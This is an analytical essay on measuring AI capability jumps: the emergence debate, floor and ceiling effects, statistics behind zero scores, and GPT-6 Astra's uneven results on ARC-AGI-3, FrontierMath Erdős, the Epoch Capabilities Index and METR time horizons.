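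The method could also miss real jumps. Suppose a hundred model families each jump from 0% to 80%, but at sizes spread widely between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters. The average over all families would still rise gradually. The fitted curve lets the overall level vary by architecture, but not the size at which a jump occurs. Models of the same size also differ greatly in training. Du and colleagues cite a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model that can outperform the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

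Plotting the logarithm of the score can also make a steep rise look gradual. If a score starts at 1% and doubles whenever the model's size doubles, it rises to 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%. The first step adds 1 percentage point and the last adds 32, but the points form a straight line when score and size are both on logarithmic scales. The curve for GSM8K was close to straight on these scales.

Finally, many models in the sample are not independent, since 63% of the sample was fine-tuned from existing models and 54% used the Llama architecture. Only about 2% had more than 35 billion parameters, but Wei and colleagues had reported many of their jumps above that size. The analysis is good evidence that there is no single size at which open models in general suddenly improve, but weak evidence about what happens within one family. It is also compatible with the random-seed experiments, in which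 averages rose gradually while individual runs jumped.

### From model size to release dates

Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes, usually within one family. A chart of scores on a new benchmark over time instead shows models from different companies in order of release. From one point to the next, the size, training data, training method and harness may all have changed. A jump in the chart therefore cannot establish that performance rises suddenly at a certain model size, and scores may still jump between releases even if performance improves gradually with size.

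Two causes of apparent jumps from the emergence dispute still apply: strict scoring, and coarse resolution from too few items or models. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, checked 394 claims that one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard was better than the model ranked just below it, and found that the difference lacked statistical support in 391 of them.

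Yang and Chen made this check before accounting for the possibility that a developer tests several private versions of a model and publishes only the best result. A chart of record scores has a similar bias. However, models next to each other on a crowded leaderboard usually have very close scores, so Yang and Chen's finding is a reason to distrust gaps of a point or two, but not the gains of 20 or 30 points on ARC-AGI-3.

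Choosing questions that language models have failed can also contribute to jumps on new benchmarks. The organisers chose questions for Humanity's Last Exam this way, which partly explains its low starting scores. MMLU consists of high-school, college and professional exam questions that were not selected on this basis.

The gradual measures from the emergence experiments are hard to use on these benchmarks. Developers of leading models generally don't publish training loss, and many don't let outsiders see the probability of every possible answer. A game in ARC-AGI-3 can also have many good sequences of moves, so there is no single correct sequence to measure the probability of. Testers can still count completed levels or give a model many attempts, but a model can still score zero on both measures.

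Models with the same loss got about the same scores in the experiment by Du and colleagues. An index of general capability can serve as a rough substitute for loss, so if general capability alone determined ARC-AGI-3 scores, models with the same index value should also score about the same. Epoch AI's *Models* lists a value of 162 for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but they scored 7.8% and 30.2% respectively on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness. The index is imprecise, and the two models may have had different memory features, but the gap suggests that abilities or training specific to this kind of task also mattered.

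Most of the recent ARC-AGI-3 scores are either above 96% or no higher than about 10%, which resembles the two clusters in the random-seed experiments. This is weak evidence of a common cause, because Zhao and colleagues changed only the seed, while the models on ARC Prize's list differ in almost everything. A steep score curve combined with a wide range of abilities would produce the same two groups. To tell these explanations apart, a developer would have to retrain one model, or at least part of it, with different seeds and test every copy.

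The curve's steepness may depend on what a benchmark requires. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* tested 15 language models on tasks rated for 18 kinds of demand, such as attention or knowledge of a subject. For attention, the models mostly succeeded at levels 1 and 2 and failed from level 5 upwards, with a steep drop in between. For knowledge of the social sciences, success declined more gradually. If a benchmark concentrates on one level of a demand where success drops steeply, scores could go from floor to ceiling after a fairly small improvement in the models.

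The timing of a jump can also depend on when developers start training for a task. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Snell and colleagues in which fine-tuning on a task made the ability appear in smaller models than it did without fine-tuning. The same could happen after a new benchmark's format becomes public. Models that could learn the task might score near zero until a developer trains them on something similar, and then improve within one release.

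## GPT-6 Astra: one model on tests of very different difficulty

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 2 September 2026, it published the model's scores on dozens of benchmarks. These scores show how the same model performs on different tests. Astra scored far higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one benchmark and almost the same on another. On a third, it scored well below rival models from Anthropic.

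### A leap, a small gain and a step back

The ARC-AGI-3 scores below come from ARC Prize's standard harness. Astra scored higher, at 99.9%, with its earlier reasoning preserved. Epoch AI measured the scores on FrontierMath Erdős, a set of unsolved mathematics problems. The other scores come from OpenAI's launch table.

| Test | Astra | Sol | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
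| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | 7.8% | – | – | 30.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 73.2% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Artificial Analysis index (v4.1.1) | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 | 62.1 | 63.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | – | 65.0% | 63.8% | 63.6% |

Astra beat Sol by 55 points on ARC-AGI-3, 15 on Tier 4, 3 on the Erdős problems and 0.3 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) with tools, it scored 8 points below Claude Fable 5.1 and also below Claude Mythos Preview, which had scored 64.7% five months earlier.

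Some of the disagreement comes from measuring gains in percentage points. In log-odds, Astra's gain over Sol is about 3.0 on ARC-AGI-3 and 2.1 on Tier 4, so gains of 55 and 15 points may reflect improvements of fairly similar size. Sol had already scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which left even less room for improvement, and Astra scored 96.0%.

The scale can't fully explain the uneven gains, because gains also differ between tests with scores in the middle of the range. On Terminal-Bench Science, Sol scored 22.4% and Astra 64.6%. On LifeSciBench, Sol scored 59.9% and Astra 60.3%. Astra therefore improved far more at the kind of work in Terminal-Bench Science, unless faulty items limit LifeSciBench scores to about 60%.

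The HLE result is also unlikely to be an artefact of the scale or of chance. Astra scored 7.8 points below Fable 5.1, and with 2,500 questions the standard error of that difference is about 1.4 points. Astra may know less, since on the later HLE-Diamond it matched Claude Opus 5.5 on the reasoning questions but scored 8 points lower on the knowledge questions. Different search tools and safeguards could also contribute. The table has no score for Sol, so it shows only that Astra scored below Anthropic's models, not that it scored below OpenAI's own.

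Artificial Analysis reported two different results for Astra on its index within about a week. It first found that Astra performed about as well as Sol, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra at 53, level with Fable 5.1 and 6 points above Sol. Fable 5.1's score had dropped from 65.7 to 53, so the tests in the index must have changed. The firm's current page for Astra lists a score of 57.

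The choice of tests matters because Astra's results were uneven. Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored 19 points higher than Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, and 9 points higher on a test of business workflows. But its Elo rating was about 45 points lower than Sol's on GDPval-AA v2, which compares models' work on tasks from 44 occupations. Under the usual Elo formula, that gap means Sol's work would win about 56% of direct comparisons.

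Two cybersecurity tests use the same type of task with different items. On ExploitBench, where a model turns known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, Sol scored 78.5% and Astra 100%. OpenAI then built a version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months, partly because models might have learned about the older ones in training. On this version, Sol scored 5.5% and Astra 39.0%. The first test was too easy to show how much better Astra was, while the second left room for higher scores.

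### FrontierMath Erdős

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, some of which became central to their fields. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that catalogues 1,217 of them. He picked the problems he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 that were still unsolved in August 2026. Epoch AI introduced the resulting benchmark on 1 September in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, required that a human solution to any of the problems would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

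The benchmark has 68 items, which cover 65 numbered problems. One conjecture is that for every whole number n above 2, the fraction 4/n is the sum of three different fractions with numerator 1. Nobody knew the answers, so a model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, and a program called Comparator checks every step. A correct guess without a proof scores nothing, so the floor is 0%. The main remaining source of error is how a conjecture is stated in Lean. Volunteers on a Google DeepMind project had already translated 50 of the 68 items. Epoch AI translated the other 18 with AI, and Bloom reviewed them.

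Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can use algebra software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. Epoch AI tested five models: Astra, Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5. Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four solved none.

One of Astra's solutions was to problem 74, which concerns how many colours a network needs so that linked points have different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if every finite part of it was extremely close to needing only two. Astra disproved this for $218. Its other solution, to problem 126, proved a conjecture about prime factors and cost $247.

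OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software calculated its costs at Sol's rates, which were about half as high. Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. In the same run, it solved problem 1 for $405, but Epoch AI excluded that solution because it exceeded the official $300 limit. Astra therefore scored 2 of 68 at the official limit and 3 of 68 at nearly twice that limit.

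The benchmark is likely to produce long stretches of zeros because its scoring is all-or-nothing. A model that finds a correct argument still fails if it can't write the argument in Lean, which can be a huge task. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its written proof was 18 pages, but the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

Choosing only unsolved problems also had an effect similar to filtering against models, because it excluded the three to five Erdős problems of this calibre that Bloom estimates AI had already solved. He set no upper limit on difficulty, so the problems probably vary widely in difficulty and scores may rise gradually, as they did on HLE. Scores could still jump at times, because seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and one new idea might solve several of them.

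### What a zero allows

A score of zero does not mean that a model has no chance of success. If its average chance of solving a conjecture on the list is p, the probability that it fails all 68 is at most

(1 − p)^68

Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest average chance that is still reasonably compatible with a zero:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/68) ≈ 4.3%

A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of items, which gives 4.4%. The limit is about 6% for the 48 problems of the old FrontierMath Tier 4 and about 0.1% for the 2,500 questions of HLE. When Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0% on Tier 4 in July 2025, its true rate could have been nearly as high as the 6.3% scored by the leader, o4-mini.

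Astra's score of 2.9% on the Erdős problems is also below the upper limit for a score of zero. Comparing the results problem by problem doesn't clearly separate Astra from Sol either. Astra solved two conjectures that Sol did not, and there were none that only Sol solved. If the two models were equally good, the same model would have solved both conjectures half the time, just as two coin tosses match half the time.

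Comparing all five models gives slightly better evidence. If they were equally good, there would be a 20% chance that one model got both successes, and a 4% chance that Astra in particular did. Astra was the newest model and the obvious favourite, so the lower figure is arguably fairer. Even so, this is little evidence from a run that cost about $20,000 for Astra alone.

A score of zero also sets no lower limit on Sol's true rate. It could be 4% or 0.004%, which are nearly 7 units apart in log-odds, so the scores are consistent with either a small or an enormous improvement from Sol to Astra.

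### More attempts and larger budgets

Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts at the same conjectures, with larger budgets and some changes to the harness. Across all attempts, including the benchmark run, Astra solved five conjectures at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000. Adamczewski and Bloom list every success.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
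| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The two official successes were clearly not flukes, because Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, always for less than $300. Six successes in six attempts would be unlikely if the success rate were below about 61%, and four in four would be unlikely if it were below about 47%. Even a model with those two success rates would fail both problems only 21% of the time if it had one attempt at each. All four other models failed both, which is much stronger evidence that Astra was better than they were as a group.

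The other three successes all cost more than $300, so at the official limit they would have been indistinguishable from complete failure. Problem 1, which dates from 1931, was probably the oldest Erdős problem still open. Astra disproved it in half of its attempts, but its official score on the problem is zero.

The same model can therefore have several scores on the same items. It solved 2.9% of the conjectures under the official rules. Adding up its success rates in the table gives about 4.7% for a typical single attempt with a larger budget, and it solved 7.4% in at least one attempt. These figures are rough because budgets and settings varied between attempts.

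Repeated failures also limit how high Astra's true success rate could be on the conjectures it never solved. Astra failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, so its average chance of success per attempt was probably below 1.7%. The rate for any single conjecture is much less certain, because after three failures it could still be as high as 63% at the same level of confidence. A hundred failures would lower that limit to 3%, but a hundred attempts at all 68 conjectures would cost about $2 million per model, at $300 per attempt. Hu and colleagues could run up to 100,000 attempts per item because their models were tiny.

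Only Astra received these extra attempts, so they show how the problems differed in difficulty for Astra but not how far behind the other models were. SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, has results from repeated attempts for two models. According to OpenAI, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol had had the same 55.9% chance on every task, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts. Most of its failures were therefore on tasks it failed nearly every time, whereas Astra could usually solve the tasks it missed by trying again.

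By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The 25% counts solutions by anyone, with any budget and any number of attempts, so a chart that went from Astra's 3% to 25% in eight weeks would show another dramatic jump without comparing two models' scores.

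### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An ability scale can combine a benchmark that gives mostly zeros with one that is nearly saturated. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the method of Ho and colleagues, which gives each model one capability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI requires scores on at least four benchmarks. It fits all the models and benchmarks together, so new results can slightly change the values of old models. For convenience, it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

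Scores near 0% or 100% contribute little to the estimate, so Epoch AI requires each model in its separate mathematics and software engineering indexes to have at least two scores between 5% and 95%. Astra's results on Tier 4 and the Erdős problems both fall outside that range, so even together they would give only a vague idea of its mathematical ability.

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that each set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier non-reasoning models. The table compares recent models with this line. Astra came out after the fit, and its value of 166 comes from a later, rounded list.

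| Model | Release date (2026) | ECI | Trend on that date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 163.1 | −2.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 163.7 | −2.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 166 | 165.3 | about +0.7 |

Astra set a record but was almost exactly on the trend. It gained 4 points over Sol in eight weeks, about twice the usual pace, partly because Sol had been below the trend. The later list puts Sol at 162, so the scale may have shifted upwards by up to a point, which would remove Astra's small lead over the trend.

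However, this test is not sensitive to jumps. The 90% prediction interval for a record model released that week was 162.0 to 170.8. Astra could have been 5 points above the line, equal to more than four months of progress, and still been within that interval.

Claude Mythos Preview, from April, may have been above the trend. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about the model, describes Anthropic's own version of the index, which adds internal benchmarks. In that version, the trend became 1.86 to 4.28 times as steep after an earlier model, depending on which one Anthropic chose as the dividing point. That wide range is a reason for caution. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which made its position on the scale less certain.

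### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), calls the model's 50% time horizon. A model with an eight-hour horizon has an even chance of succeeding at tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, however long the model itself takes.

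As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the original procedure, METR ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a logistic curve to its success rate:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (log horizon − log task length)))

With natural logarithms and a slope of 1, the formula for the success rate simplifies to horizon ÷ (horizon + task length). A model with an eight-hour horizon would succeed on 89% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

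A time horizon has no upper limit, but the tasks used to measure it are limited in number and length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lists only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and finds that the choice of tasks matters more than how they are analysed. By February 2026, the strongest models could do nearly all of them. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

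That result looked like a jump because Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours only two and a half months earlier. Cotra writes that horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. With a seven-month doubling time, Opus 4.6 should have reached a little over six hours. That figure is about half the estimate but within the confidence interval, so a ceiling effect left it unclear whether the model was above the trend.

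In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results using longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including Astra, can do tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. If Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours, that doubling time implies a horizon of about 45 hours for a model released when Astra was. A working week of about 40 hours is not above that, but the comparison is rough because the tasks changed and Opus 4.6's horizon is uncertain.

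The update also contains a new floor effect. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models may be getting better at this work, but a count of useful designs can't show improvement while every design fails.

An attempt to measure Astra's time horizon without step-by-step reasoning had the opposite problem, because some of the tests were too easy. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used 37 benchmarks, and Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, so the logistic curve no longer fitted well. To get a rough estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. The resulting horizon therefore depends partly on that assumption.

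### The choice of unit

An ability scale removes the floor and the ceiling, but its units depend on the assumed shape of the curve. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure can show how much better one model is than another. On the logistic curve, going from 27% to 50% takes about the same increase in ability as going from 88% to 95%. The ECI assumes that every benchmark follows this curve, differing only in difficulty and slope. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but this depends on the assumed curve.

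The scores would fit equally well on a different scale. Take the logistic curve for a test of difficulty 4, and replace each ability value x with exp(x), which keeps the models in the same order. The curve changes from 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − 4))) to

score = new ability / (new ability + 54.6)

where 54.6 is exp(4), the difficulty on the new scale.

| Model | Ability on the first scale | Ability on the second scale | Predicted score on both |
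|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2% |
| B | 1 | 2.7 | 5% |
| C | 2 | 7.4 | 12% |
| D | 3 | 20.1 | 27% |
| E | 4 | 54.6 | 50% |

The five models improve by equal steps on the first scale, but on the second, the step from D to E is larger than all the earlier progress combined. No set of scores could show which scale is right, because both predict the same scores. The same is true of any other way of stretching the scale that preserves the order, provided the curves change to match.

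When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it estimated that a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, so a straight line on the ECI corresponds roughly to an exponential curve in hours. By Lewis's figures, the time horizon was 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. That increase of 426 minutes is larger than all of AI's progress up to Opus 4.5, but it amounts to about 1.3 doublings, after many earlier ones.

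Lewis also found that a model's horizon doubles for roughly every 6 percentage points it gains on METR's tasks. This means that when the horizon grows exponentially, the percentage score rises nearly linearly. METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours, so each time the horizon doubles, a model can complete a similar number of new tasks.

Whether Astra was above the trend depends on the unit, because a trend that is straight on one scale curves on another. Changing the unit can't change the order of the models or their release dates, so on every such scale the field took 40 days to go from Opus 5's level on ARC-AGI-3 to Astra's. The scale affects only how large that step was compared with the others.

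### Agreement between separate scales

Agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is still useful evidence because they measure difficulty differently. Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from AI models' scores, while METR bases a task's difficulty mainly on how long people need. Tasks that take people longer are generally harder for models too, which wasn't guaranteed, and the logarithm of the horizon tracks the ECI fairly well. At 5 points per doubling, the ECI's rise of 14 points a year implies that the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's 3.6.

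Lewis accepts that the link between human time and AI success is real, but doubts that the two scales are fully independent. Both show progress speeding up in 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. Many new benchmarks also appeared around then, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. METR's set combines very short tasks with longer, multi-step ones, which probably have steeper curves too. If so, steady progress could have made both trends curve upwards as models moved on to the steeper tests. WeirdML, a separate benchmark with a gentler slope, showed no acceleration.

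This is a good reason to doubt the size of the 2024 acceleration, which Ho and colleagues also found. It matters less for the Astra results, because a shared flaw would have to hide a real jump on both scales at once. The agreement between the two scales makes it less likely that Astra was a sudden break in general ability, but it can't show that progress was steady in any absolute sense, since two scales can agree without either having a natural unit.

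Both scales also depend on benchmark tasks, which can differ greatly from ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons inferred from the ECI with data on AI performance inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.
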